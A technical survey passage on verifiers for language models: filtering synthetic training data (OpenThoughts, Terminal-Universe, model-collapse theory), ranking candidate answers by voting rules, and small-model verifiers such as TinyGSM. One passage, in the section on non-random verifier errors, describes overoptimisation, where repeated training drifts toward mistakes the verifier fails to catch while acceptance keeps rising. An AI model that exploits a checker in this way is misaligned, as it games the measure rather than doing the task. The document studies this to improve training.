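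Filtering solutions to 53,125 mathematics questions at these settings takes up to 8.9 million calls, and training the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 hours. Each later problem needs up to 167 fewer calls, so the calls saved would equal those used for filtering after about 53,000 problems, not counting the computation for training. The comparison did not include majority voting, which would have needed only the eight calls used to generate the candidates.

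### The OpenThoughts experiments

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about filters. Their project, OpenThoughts, builds public training data for reasoning models, and they ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to decide how to build it. To test filtering, they had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, write 63,200 answers in each subject. They then applied a filter, drew 31,600 of the answers that passed, and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them.

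One filter used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a prompted verifier that judged whether an answer to a question was correct without seeing a reference answer. Another used GPT-4o-mini to keep the answers that agreed with the most common one. A third used a simple text classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's. This classifier is not a verifier in the sense used here, because its training labels recorded which model wrote an answer rather than whether it was correct. The remaining filters selected answers by length, language or formatting.

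Each column of the table gives the average score on tests in the subject of the training data.

| Training answers | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200, unfiltered | 65.6% | 27.4% | 51.9% |
| 31,600 chosen at random | 64.8% | 25.1% | 48.8% |
| 31,600 judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 61.4% | 25.5% | 46.4% |
| 31,600 agreeing with the most common answer | 62.3% | 26.6% | 47.1% |
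| 31,600 chosen by the text classifier | 62.8% | 27.2% | 47.7% |

No filter gave a significant improvement over training on all the answers, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final recipe. They used the recipe to build a dataset of 1.2 million examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, the best result at the time for a model of that size trained on public data.

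The full dataset is twice as large as a filtered one, so the random half is the fairer comparison for judging a filter. By that standard, filters helped with programming. Seven of the eight raised the average over all subjects to 0.8 to 2.5 points above the random half's, and the text classifier matched the full dataset with half the examples. In mathematics, no filter beat the random half. The prompted verifier lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 points, more than twice the combined standard error, so it probably did some harm.

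Answer checkers also gave mixed results. For an earlier dataset of 114,000 examples, the project had removed wrong solutions using answer matching and unit tests. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% after training on the checked version and 45.0% after training on the unchecked one. A 32-billion-parameter model did better with the checked data, scoring 64.5% compared with 62.1%.

Guha and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write tests for programs that had none. Training on 16,000 examples whose Python programs passed the tests gave 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5% for 16,000 random examples. The random set also did better on two other programming benchmarks. A weaker model can write incorrect tests, which may reject correct programs.

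### Filtering on harder tasks

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Universe*, found that filtering helped only on their harder tasks. Their models are agents that work on software by typing commands in a terminal. A strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, attempted many tasks, and the researchers trained the smaller Qwen3.5-27B on records of these attempts. They compared training on all the records with training on only those that passed a filter.

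The filter is an answer checker with machine-written tests, though it is called a verifier. For each task, an agent reads the description and the files, writes a suite of tests, and runs it on the finished work. The filter keeps a record only if every test passes. Qwen3.7-Max powered both the solving agent and the test-writing agent, so a wrong solution could pass if the model misread the task the same way both times.

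The easier tasks involved a single software project, and 72.3% of attempts passed. Training on all 35,100 attempts gave a score of 56.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a collection of terminal tasks, and training on only the 25,400 that passed gave 56.4%. The harder tasks required the agent to study one project and build a similar feature in another, and only 49.2% of attempts passed. Training on all 7,100 of these attempts gave a score of 53.2%, and training on only the 3,500 that passed gave 55.4%. The model scored 46.2% without any of this training.

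On the harder tasks, the filter added 2.2 points while discarding half the data. Scores typically varied by about that much between test runs, 2.1 points for one model and 2.7 for the other. Each score is an average of six runs, so the difference is more credible than one between two single runs. But the researchers report only one trained model of each kind, and training the same model again might change its score by a similar amount.

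### Why the results differ

A filter has little to remove when most solutions are correct. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues. Their filter removed 28% of the easier records, which had little effect, and half of the harder ones, which helped somewhat. The same explanation may apply to OpenThoughts if DeepSeek-R1 answered most of the questions correctly, but Guha and colleagues don't report how often it did.

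The quality of the filter also matters. GPT-4o-mini was judging a much stronger model, and Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often accept a strong generator's mistakes. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 was right 80% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 90% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. By the earlier formula for the correct share of accepted solutions, filtering would raise that share only from 80% to 86%. Noise could easily hide such a small improvement, but the weak filter would not explain why the mathematics score fell.

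The difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain why Lee and Liang got better results from a prompted verifier than Guha and colleagues did. Lee and Liang took their questions from OpenThoughts, and the mathematics questions seem to be those in its final dataset. That dataset has 850,000 mathematics examples with 16 answers per question, or 53,125 questions, exactly the number Lee and Liang used. However, the same questions would be harder for Qwen3-4B than for DeepSeek-R1, so Qwen3-4B's solutions would contain more mistakes for a filter to remove.

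Difficulty may also matter because filters change which questions remain. In the OpenThoughts experiments, the 63,200 answers came from about 4,000 questions, with 16 answers per question. A random filter keeps about eight answers to each question. A filter for correctness keeps nearly all the answers to an easy question and few or none to a hard one, so the training set becomes easier. Elsewhere in the project, Guha and colleagues found that selecting mathematics questions that drew long responses from GPT-4.1-mini raised the mathematics score from 56.6% to 66.0%. Such questions tend to be harder, so a shift toward easier ones could cancel or outweigh the benefit of removing wrong answers. Guha and colleagues did not test this directly, but it would explain the prompted verifier's loss in mathematics. Lee and Liang limited the effect by keeping at most one solution per question.

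Filtering also shrinks the training set. Halving the OpenThoughts training set at random lowered scores by 0.8 points in mathematics, 2.3 in programming and 3.1 in science. A filter has to offset that loss before it improves results. New tasks appear to help more than extra solutions to existing ones. Wu and colleagues raised their score from 53.2% to 56.0% by doubling the number of software projects, but adding a second solution to each existing task raised it only to 53.9%. A filter therefore does more harm when it removes every solution to a task than when it removes a few of many.

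A faulty answer checker makes this worse by rejecting good solutions. Guha and colleagues replaced a language model that compared answers with math-verify, the rule-based checker whose failures Xin catalogued. The training set shrank from 114,000 examples to 83,000, and the trained model's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 44.0% to 22.7%. Losing about a quarter of the data at random would be unlikely to halve the score, so the rules probably rejected correct answers in complicated forms, which are more common on hard problems.

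In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026), the benefits and drawbacks of filtering roughly cancelled out. A 30-billion-parameter model attempted 2,500 competition problems, and another model with access to a reference solution judged that it had solved 768. A 4-billion-parameter student scored 60.6% on three years of AIME problems when trained on all 2,500 attempts and 59.9% when trained on only the 768 successes. On proofs marked out of 7, it averaged 0.97 with all the attempts and 1.04 with only the successes.

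Repairing failures worked better than discarding them. Mahdavi and colleagues had the judging model cut off a failed attempt after its last useful step and insert a hint, so that the original model could continue. This produced 1,362 more accepted solutions, covering problems that an ordinary filter would have removed. After the researchers removed 121 with technical defects, such as reasoning in the final answer, the student trained on the combined set scored 64.4% on AIME and 1.15 on proofs.

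The last explanation is that a student model learns from a stronger model's solutions even when they are wrong. A long failed attempt may still show how to set up a problem, try a special case or check a result. A model that trains on its own solutions can already do everything they contain, and fitting an unfiltered sample of them perfectly would leave it unchanged. Any new information has to come from the filter, which makes some kinds of solution more common than others. This would explain why filtering mattered much more for Lee and Liang, whose model trained on its own solutions, than for Guha and colleagues, whose student trained on DeepSeek-R1's.

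Other results suggest that which model writes the solutions can matter more than whether they are filtered. Wu and colleagues trained their student on 35,800 existing records from various agents, and its average score fell from 47.0% to 36.7%. When Qwen3.7-Max attempted the same tasks again, training on its unfiltered records raised the score to 52.1%. In the OpenThoughts experiments, generating solutions with QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, instead of DeepSeek-R1 raised the mathematics score from 64.8% to 71.6%, a larger gain than any answer filter produced. QwQ-32B scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several tests, so a model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well other models learn from its solutions.

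The reversal between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OpenThoughts models fits this explanation too. The smaller student had more to learn from DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts, while the larger one was closer to DeepSeek-R1's level, so removing DeepSeek-R1's mistakes could have helped it more. Two student sizes are too few to establish a trend, though.

Training on its own unfiltered solutions helped Qwen3-4B in mathematics and science, although the simplest form of the explanation predicts that such training always fails. One likely reason is that the data were partly filtered. Lee and Liang discarded solutions that were incomplete or lacked a final answer, and a model that runs out of space on a problem has often failed to solve it. This can't fully explain the result, because they applied the same rule to programming, where training on unfiltered data hurt performance. However, in a 2026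 study that Lee and Liang cite as the closest to their own, Ruixiang Zhang and colleagues improved models' programming ability by training them on their own raw solutions without a verifier.

The strongest case for filtering thus comes from a model that has no reference answers and trains on its own solutions after a prompted verifier filters them. V-STaR's trained verifier had a different task, since it filtered programs that had already passed their tests.

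## What theory says about training on filtered data

Qwen3-4B got worse at programming when it trained on its own unfiltered solutions, and repeating such training can do more damage. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this decline over successive generations "model collapse". Rare content disappears first, and later generations produce a narrow range of output that barely resembles the original data. The main cause is that a finite sample of a model's output can miss rare content. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the output on average, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of missing it, and a new model that learns only from that sample can't bring it back. Limited model capacity and imperfect training add errors. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned successive copies of OPT-125m, a small language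 model from Meta, each on text generated by the previous copy. Later copies predicted real text less well, but the loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

A filter can add information that the generator lacks, and theorists have tried to work out how accurate it must be.

### A threshold for one round of filtering

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) answered this for a simple classification task. Each example is a point from one of two overlapping groups, and its label gives the group. A generator labels the points and mislabels a fraction e of them. A filter then keeps each correctly labeled point with probability φ and each mislabeled one with probability ψ. These probabilities are a and b in the earlier formula for accepted solutions. A linear classifier, which separates the groups with a flat boundary, learns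 from the points that remain.

Feng and colleagues proved that with unlimited data the classifier becomes as accurate as any classifier could be if

e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If e is above this threshold, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the right labels.

At the threshold, the filter keeps correct and wrong labels in equal proportion. By the earlier formula, it keeps them in the ratio (1−e)·φ to e·ψ, so correct labels are the majority if (1−e)·φ > e·ψ. This rearranges to e < φ/(φ+ψ), the condition above.

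Suppose a filter keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. The threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, so training succeeds as long as fewer than 75% of the generator's labels are wrong. If 700 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the filter keeps 270 correct labels and 210 wrong ones. If 800 are wrong, it keeps 180 correct and 240 wrong, and training fails. Without a filter, training uses every label and the threshold is 50%.

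A bare majority is enough because the theorem assumes that the filter's decisions are independent and depend only on whether a label is correct, so its errors average out with unlimited data. It also assumes that any two points in the same group are about equally similar, which in effect rules out clusters of hard cases where errors could concentrate.

With limited data, accuracy changes gradually instead of jumping at the threshold. In simulations, a perfect filter gave results as good as training on correct labels. With a weaker filter, training on about 10,000 examples worked better than training on more, perhaps because the extra data also taught the classifier the filter's mistakes more precisely.

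### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. They trained it on 200,000 examples to compute the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 matrix, which describe how the matrix stretches space. An answer counted as correct if its total error was within 1%.

The transformer got 20.2% right when it wrote the most probable token at each step. Feng and colleagues then used beam search, which keeps several probable answers in progress at once. With 50 beams, the answer with the highest probability under the model was right only 19.2% of the time. Choosing the most accurate of the 50 would have raised the score to 60.4%. The model could often produce a good answer, but its probabilities didn't reliably identify which one it was.

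The researchers next had the model label new matrices and filtered the results. Their filter compared each prediction with the true eigenvalues, kept every correct one, and let through a chosen share of the wrong ones at random. They then trained new transformers from scratch on the filtered data. Without filtering, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original number, produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled.

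The new model began to beat the generator when the filter's threshold reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, but the generator's accuracy is 20.2%, so its error rate is about 80%. At a threshold of 0.65, the filter lets through 54% of wrong predictions, so only about a third of the training examples are correct. The new model evidently did not need a majority of correct examples to beat the generator. Wrong eigenvalues can differ from the correct ones in many ways, sometimes only slightly, whereas in a two-label task each example has only one possible wrong label.

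The benefit also depended on which model learned from the data. With a looser tolerance of 2%, a new transformer trained on a million rejection-sampled examples reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for the generator. Further training the generator on such examples lowered its accuracy to 61.8%, but training it on the best of 50 beams for each matrix instead raised its accuracy to 74.1%. Choosing among beams can supply better answers for the matrices that the generator gets wrong, which rejection sampling discards.

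In a test on ordinary text, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The model then summarized all the articles, and the researchers tried several ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on. They measured quality by ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the professional one.

One filter kept the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability. Another used Llama-3, a newer model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the whole collection and that wrote better summaries. Training on Llama-2's selection produced a model that beat the original generator, but training on Llama-3's selection worked about as well as training on a random one. The thresholds the researchers calculated for the two filters predicted this order.

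Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 gave higher scores to summaries that were easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's scores were less closely related to the text Llama-2 had written. Each model scored a summary by how likely it was to generate that summary, not by whether the summary was accurate, so the result doesn't show that a stronger model is worse at explicit verification. Llama-2 also gained from articles outside its original training set. A model that filters new answers to old questions would not get this benefit.

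### Repeated rounds lead to the verifier's beliefs

Feng's theorem covers one round of training. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model generates data, filters them and retrains many times. They used linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs and learns the weights.

In the simplest case, a model learns a single number. Suppose the true value is 10, and the model's estimate from a few real measurements is 9.2. The model generates many numbers around 9.2, with a standard deviation of 1. A verifier accepts those between 9.5 and 11.5, and their average becomes the new estimate. The accepted numbers average 10.15, so the error falls from 0.8 to 0.15. But repeating the process moves the estimate to 10.40, then 10.47, and eventually to 10.5, the middle of the accepted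 range. An error remains because the range contains the true value but is not centered on it. The final error of 0.5 is smaller than the original error but more than three times the error after one round.

Yi and colleagues give a formula for the error after one round. Let n₀ be the number of real measurements and n₁ the number of accepted synthetic ones. Measured in units of the noise variance, the expected squared error is approximately

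m₂/n₁ + m₂²/n₀ + m₁²

if a small correction is left out. Here m₂ is the variance of the accepted numbers as a fraction of the original variance, and is always below 1. The filter's bias, m₁, is the distance by which it would shift the average of numbers generated around the true value. The first term is new sampling noise, which shrinks as the model generates more data. The second is what remains of the original estimate's random error. The last doesn't shrink with more data of either kind.

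The original estimate has an expected squared error of 1/n₀, so filtering helps if it removes more random error than it adds bias. A verifier that accepts numbers within one standard deviation of its center has an m₂ of about 0.29. With 100 real measurements and unlimited synthetic ones, this verifier lowers the expected squared error from 0.01 to about 0.0008 if it is perfectly centered. If its center is off by more than about 0.13 standard deviations, one round makes the estimate worse. With 10,000 real measurements, this threshold falls to about 0.013 standard deviations, so a verifier that improves a weak generator can make a strong one worse.

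The same tradeoff applies to each direction in which the weights of the full regression can vary. The verifier is centered on θ_c, its best estimate of the true weights θ*, and accepts an example if the answer is close enough to the one θ_c would give. Yi and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance between the model's weights and θ_c shrinks by at least a constant factor each round, apart from a sampling error. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, this error disappears and the model converges to θ_c, whether or not θ_c is correct.

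An unbiased verifier therefore leads the model to the truth, although this takes several rounds even with unlimited data. A slightly biased verifier makes early gains stall or partly reverse, and a badly biased one leaves the model worse than it started. A stricter verifier brings the model to the same result faster. In the one-number version, a verifier that rejects only numbers above some limit has no center, and the estimate drifts downward indefinitely.

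### Images and summaries over many rounds

Yi and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an image generator that they first trained on only 500 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Their verifier was a network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier scored as most likely to be real and retrained the generator on them.

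The images improved quickly and then leveled off. The best retrained model had an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Retraining without filtering severely degraded the images. The best verifier had been trained on 60,000 real images, so filtering with it could give the generator some of the information it had failed to learn. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, which stopped early or reversed.

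In the other experiment, the 135-million-parameter language model SmolLM2 learned to summarize news articles over 15 rounds. Its ROUGE-1 score rose for several rounds with filtered retraining and then leveled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no clear gain. But the filter kept the 12.5% of summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores against the true reference summaries. Because it used those references and the same kind of score as the final test, the experiment provides little evidence about verifiers that must work without references, and verifier bias cannot easily explain the plateau.

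### From a majority to imitation

Language models differ from these simplified learners in ways that can make filtering easier or harder. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem, like wrong eigenvalues, are often scattered, so the correct answer can be the most common without being the majority. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) extends the theory of repeated training to any number of classes, but its filter is meant to separate real data from synthetic data rather than correct answers from wrong ones.

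A classifier gives the more common label, but a language model trained on solutions learns to imitate them. If a quarter of the training solutions to a problem are correct, a model that imitates them perfectly will solve the problem about a quarter of the time. This removes the threshold. With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3, each round of filtering and imitation triples the odds of a correct solution. A generator that starts at 10% would reach 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%, even though 90% of its first solutions were wrong, which is above Feng's threshold of 75%.

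Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, proved a similar result for reinforcement learning with a noisy verifier. In their model, wrong solutions die out if φ is greater than ψ and take over if φ is smaller. The starting error rate affects only how long this takes, provided the generator sometimes writes a correct solution. In their experiments on Python tasks, with random errors added to the rewards, performance went from improving to declining where φ equals ψ, as predicted.

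### Errors that are not random

These results depend on the verifier making its mistakes at random. Yi and colleagues similarly criticize Feng's model for treating a generator's errors as noise added to its labels, when a real generator's errors come from what it has learned wrongly. Verifiers have consistent weaknesses too. For example, most of Iyengar's eight judges accepted the same wrong answers.

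Suppose, for example, that 30% of a generator's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of them. Another 68% contain ordinary mistakes, and the verifier accepts 30% of these solutions. The last 2% share a mistake that the verifier never detects, so it accepts them all. If the generator imitates the accepted solutions perfectly, each type's share after k rounds is proportional to its starting share times its acceptance rate to the power k.

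| Rounds of training | Correct solutions | Solutions the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 49% |
| 1 | 55% | 66% |
| 2 | 75% | 79% |
| 5 | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | 84% | 92% |
| 20 | 65% | 94% |

At the start, the verifier accepts only 32% of wrong solutions overall, so φ is far greater than ψ and the random-error theory predicts success. The unnoticed mistake still eventually becomes dominant, because the verifier accepts it slightly more often than it accepts correct work. Accuracy falls after the fifth round while the acceptance rate keeps rising, which is overoptimisation. In Yi's theorem, too, the model moves toward whatever the verifier accepts most readily.

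*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that in reinforcement learning, random verifier errors only delayed training, but systematic false acceptances could stall or ruin it. The verifier's overall error rate did not predict which outcome occurred.

### Which questions survive the filter

Even with a perfect verifier, a model may have little to learn from the filtered data. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) also studied linear regression, but they drew the inputs at random, whereas Yi used a fixed set. They compare these random inputs to questions put to a language model. Their verifier has the right answer to every question and accepts any response within a set distance of it.

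Suppose the right answer is 10, the model's responses average 12, and the verifier accepts responses within 0.5 of the right answer. If the responses have a standard deviation of 2, about 12% pass, and training on these teaches the model to answer close to 10. On a question where the model's responses average the right answer, 20% pass. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, 0.13% pass on the first question and 68% on the second, so almost all the accepted data come from questions the model already answers well.

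Sheen and Zhou find that a moderate amount of randomness in the responses is best. Too little leaves the model's errors almost unchanged however strict the verifier is, and too much adds noise. They compare this randomness to a language model's temperature setting. Their result supports the suspicion that filters in the OpenThoughts experiments did harm by removing hard questions, although a linear model can't show how large that effect was.

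A stricter filter can also increase the error when training updates only some of the model's parameters, as in a simplified version of methods such as LoRA. The fixed parameters keep their old errors, which interfere with learning the others. As the filter gets stricter, fewer examples remain to average out this interference, so the total error can fall at first and then rise. If training updates every parameter, the interference disappears, and a stricter filter reduces the error as long as the responses vary enough and enough of them pass.

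### More than one good answer

The regression results also assume a single set of true weights. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model, and that a good generator needs variety as well as quality. Variety matters in mathematics too. Cobbe and colleagues' generator scored lower on pass@100 when its attempts became more alike.

Repeated filtering tends to reduce this variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes earlier proofs that when one reward function selects the training data in every round, the average reward rises but the outputs become less and less varied. Mixing in real data only partly restores the variety. In Rad and colleagues' model of reinforcement learning, the correct approach that starts out most common eventually displaces the other correct approaches.

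In the imitation calculation, a verifier's small preference for one valid method over another compounds over rounds of training. If the verifier accepts 90% of solutions that use the first method and 80% of those that use the second, the ratio of the second method to the first falls by about 11% per round. After 20 rounds, the ratio is less than a tenth of what it was.

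## Ranking candidate answers with a verifier

When a verifier ranks candidate answers for a user, each mistake affects only one answer, whereas mistakes in filtering training data carry over to the next model. The system can also consider how many candidates give the same answer. The rule for combining this agreement with the verifier's scores can change accuracy by several points, even if the scores stay the same.

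### Rules for choosing an answer

Suppose a generator writes six solutions to a problem, with these final answers and verifier scores.

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 36 | 0.70, 0.65 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.35 |
| 40 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Best-of-N returns 42, which has the highest single score. Majority voting returns 40, the most common answer, without using the scores. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the candidates that share an answer and returns 36, which has the highest total.

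Best-of-N fails if the verifier scores a single wrong solution above all the correct ones, while majority voting fails if the generator reaches one wrong answer more often than the right one. Hosseini and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which Wendi feeds each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day. She gives the flock 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, which leaves 20 of the 60 cups for the last meal. The generator's most common answer was 2, from dividing the 40 cups already given by 20 chickens, but the V-STaR verifier picked a solution with the correct answer, 20.

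Weighted voting depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Adding 1 to every score in the table leaves the ranking unchanged, but the totals become 1.95, 3.35 and 3.45, and the answer 40 wins. If a verifier learns only to score right solutions above wrong ones, its scores could all shift like this, because its loss depends only on the differences between them. Montgomery and colleagues trained their classifier on such comparisons and added a penalty that keeps its raw scores centered on zero.

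Another rule takes a majority vote among only the top-ranked candidates. In the example, the top three are 42, 36 and 36, so 36 wins. Counting only the top candidate is best-of-N, and counting all six is ordinary majority voting. Cobbe and colleagues got the best results by counting the top 3 to 5 of 100 candidates and about the top 30 of 3,200, a smaller share. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and a vote protects against them as long as their answers differ.

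Shi and Jin's rule, pessimistic verification, starts from the average score of each answer and subtracts a penalty for having few supporters:

average score − α · ln N / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of candidates with that answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.5, the answer 42 scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 and ranks above 36, which scores 0.38. The rule switches to 36 when α passes about 0.9 and to 40 when α passes about 3.5.

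Montgomery and colleagues compared the rules on 32 candidates per problem. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model generated the candidates, and their small classifier scored them. LiveBench Math is another set of math problems.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
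| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Choosing the answer the classifier scored highest out of 32 (best-of-32) was less accurate than majority voting on all three mathematics tests. Using the same scores in the vote improved on majority voting on every test, though only by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The scores contained useful information, but the top-scored answer was often a poor choice.

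Hosseini and colleagues found no gain from weighted voting with V-STaR, possibly because V-STaR scores a solution by the probability of its whole text, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of 100 tokens scores about eight times as high as one of 120. Unless the scores are rescaled first, the largest one dominates any total, and weighted voting gives nearly the same result as best-of-N.

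All these rules combine scores that the verifier gave to each candidate separately, so the scores can contradict one another. In the example, 0.95 for 42 and 0.70 for 36 can't both be probabilities of being correct, since at most one answer is right and the two scores sum to more than 1. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes a classifier that scores each candidate using information from all of them. On hard mathematics problems, it improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over other verifiers. A version that scores solutions while the generator is still writing them reached the other verifiers' peak accuracy in less than half the time.

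### Estimating best-of-k

Measured best-of-k accuracy depends partly on which k candidates the generator samples. Cobbe et al. and Lightman et al. drew k candidates several times and averaged the results. Hosseini et al. instead scored a larger set of N candidates once and calculated the average over every subset of size k.

Sort the N candidates by score, highest first, and number them from 0. Let α_i be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (This α has nothing to do with the penalty above.) Then

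best-of-k = Σ C(N−i−1, k−1) · α_i / C(N, k)

where the sum runs from i = 0 to N−k, and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Candidate i wins in a subset if the other k−1 members all come from the N−i−1 candidates ranked below it. The formula counts the subsets in which the winner is correct and divides by the number of subsets. It assumes that no two candidates have the same score.

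If four candidates are right, wrong, right and wrong, in order from highest score to lowest, the formula for k = 2 gives (3·1 + 2·0 + 1·1) / 6, or 2/3. Listing the six pairs confirms this. The first candidate, which is right, has the higher score in three pairs. The second, which is wrong, has it in two, and the third, which is right, has it in one. The higher-scoring candidate is therefore right in four of the six pairs. For k = 1, the formula gives 1/2, the share of candidates that are correct.

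The formula removes the randomness of picking a subset, but the estimate still depends on which N candidates the model generated. Hosseini and colleagues usually estimated best-of-64 from 128 candidates. The verifier selects one of the four highest-scoring candidates in 94% of the 64-candidate subsets, so the estimate for a problem depends almost entirely on whether those four are correct. With 1,000 candidates per GSM8K problem, they found that V-STaR's advantage over majority voting was large up to k = 64 and then shrank slightly.

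### A small model that outscored its teacher

In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on synthetic data to write solutions and used a verifier to choose among them. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write 12.3 million grade-school problems with solutions as short Python programs, at a cost of about $3,600. Each prompt included a GSM8K training question and asked for ten similar problems. In one generated problem, Sarah buys ten trays of food at $50 each and eight cases of drinks at $20 each, and the program adds up the two costs. About a third of the problems include irrelevant information so that the trained model learns to ignore it.

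Liu and colleagues removed problems that were too short or contained no numbers, along with programs that did not run. They did not check whether the solutions were correct, because the new problems had no reference answers. They considered keeping only problems on which GPT-3.5 gave consistent answers, but those were easy. An early version of one of their small models solved more than 87% of them but only about 50% of the GSM8K test problems. Filtering by agreement would have removed the hard problems, as it may have done in the OpenThoughts experiments.

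The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-1.5 on this data. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 44.6% to 68.2% with a single attempt per problem. Given 32 attempts, it solved 94% of the problems at least once, so a verifier had a correct solution to select for each of those problems.

The fine-tuned model (the generator) produced the verifier's training data by writing 48 solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training questions. An answer checker labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. The verifier started as a copy of the generator and learned to predict this label at every token, as in the 2021 work. At test time, it selected the candidate with the highest score at the last token from 48 solutions. The table gives the accuracy for each generator-verifier pair.

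| Generator | No verifier (single attempt) | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1% | 68.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| 350M | 65.9% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| 1.3B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 81.5% |

The largest pair scored 81.5%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-3.5, the teacher that wrote all the generator's new training data. The generator had 48 attempts per problem and GPT-3.5 had only one, so the generator isn't necessarily the better problem solver. Still, the result shows that errors in synthetic data need not limit the whole system to the teacher's accuracy. The verifier learned from GSM8K's reference answers, which were not in the generator's synthetic training data. Liu and colleagues argue that 7,473 questions are too few to fine-tune a good generator but enough to train a good verifier.

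GPT-3.5 may have seen the GSM8K test problems during its own training and reproduced some of them. The researchers found that only 22 of 11 million distinct synthetic questions shared a run of 13 words with a test question, though this check misses paraphrases.

In these experiments, the size of the verifier mattered more than the size of the generator. A 125-million-parameter generator with a 1.3-billion-parameter verifier scored 76.1%, and the reverse pairing scored 71.7%. The first pairing also did better on SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems with altered wording, but by only 1.9 points. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had instead found that a large generator with a small verifier worked better.

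The most likely explanation is that training on 12.3 million problems had made the generators almost equally good. Without a verifier, the largest generator scored only 5.1 points higher than the smallest, so switching to it improved the candidates only a little. Generator size made a much larger difference in the 2021 study, which used 7,500 training problems. The later study's verifiers were also far smaller. A 125-million-parameter verifier is about a fiftieth the size of the 6-billion-parameter one from 2021, and may be too small to use even the coarse cues that Cobbe and colleagues suspected their verifier relied on.

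More varied training data improved the verifier as well. Liu and colleagues collected solutions from the generator at two temperatures and at three stages of its training (after 1,000, 6,000 and 12,000 steps). Accuracy was 81.5% with solutions from all three stages, compared with 78.9% from only one. Early versions of the generator write worse solutions, but their mistakes expose the verifier to more kinds of error. Montgomery and colleagues varied their verifier's training data by sampling one response to each problem from each of ten models.

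A verifier may choose correct solutions without following the reasoning. In one test problem, Sophia drives 100 miles on 4 gallons, so she can drive 300 miles on a full 12-gallon tank. The verifier correctly accepted two solutions that reach 300 and rejected one that calculates (100 + 4) / (12 − 4). But its scores partway through one of the correct solutions made little sense. Liu and colleagues suspect that it relies partly on patterns in the generator's writing.

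### A verifier for a phone

When a phone runs a language model, much of the time spent generating each token goes to loading the model's parameters from memory. Several candidates can share each load, so generating them in parallel takes little longer than generating one. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm designed a verifier for this setting in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026). They follow each solution with a short prompt about whether it is correct, and a small added layer converts the generator's internal state into a score. The generator has already processed the solution, so scoring it takes about as much computation as generating one more token.

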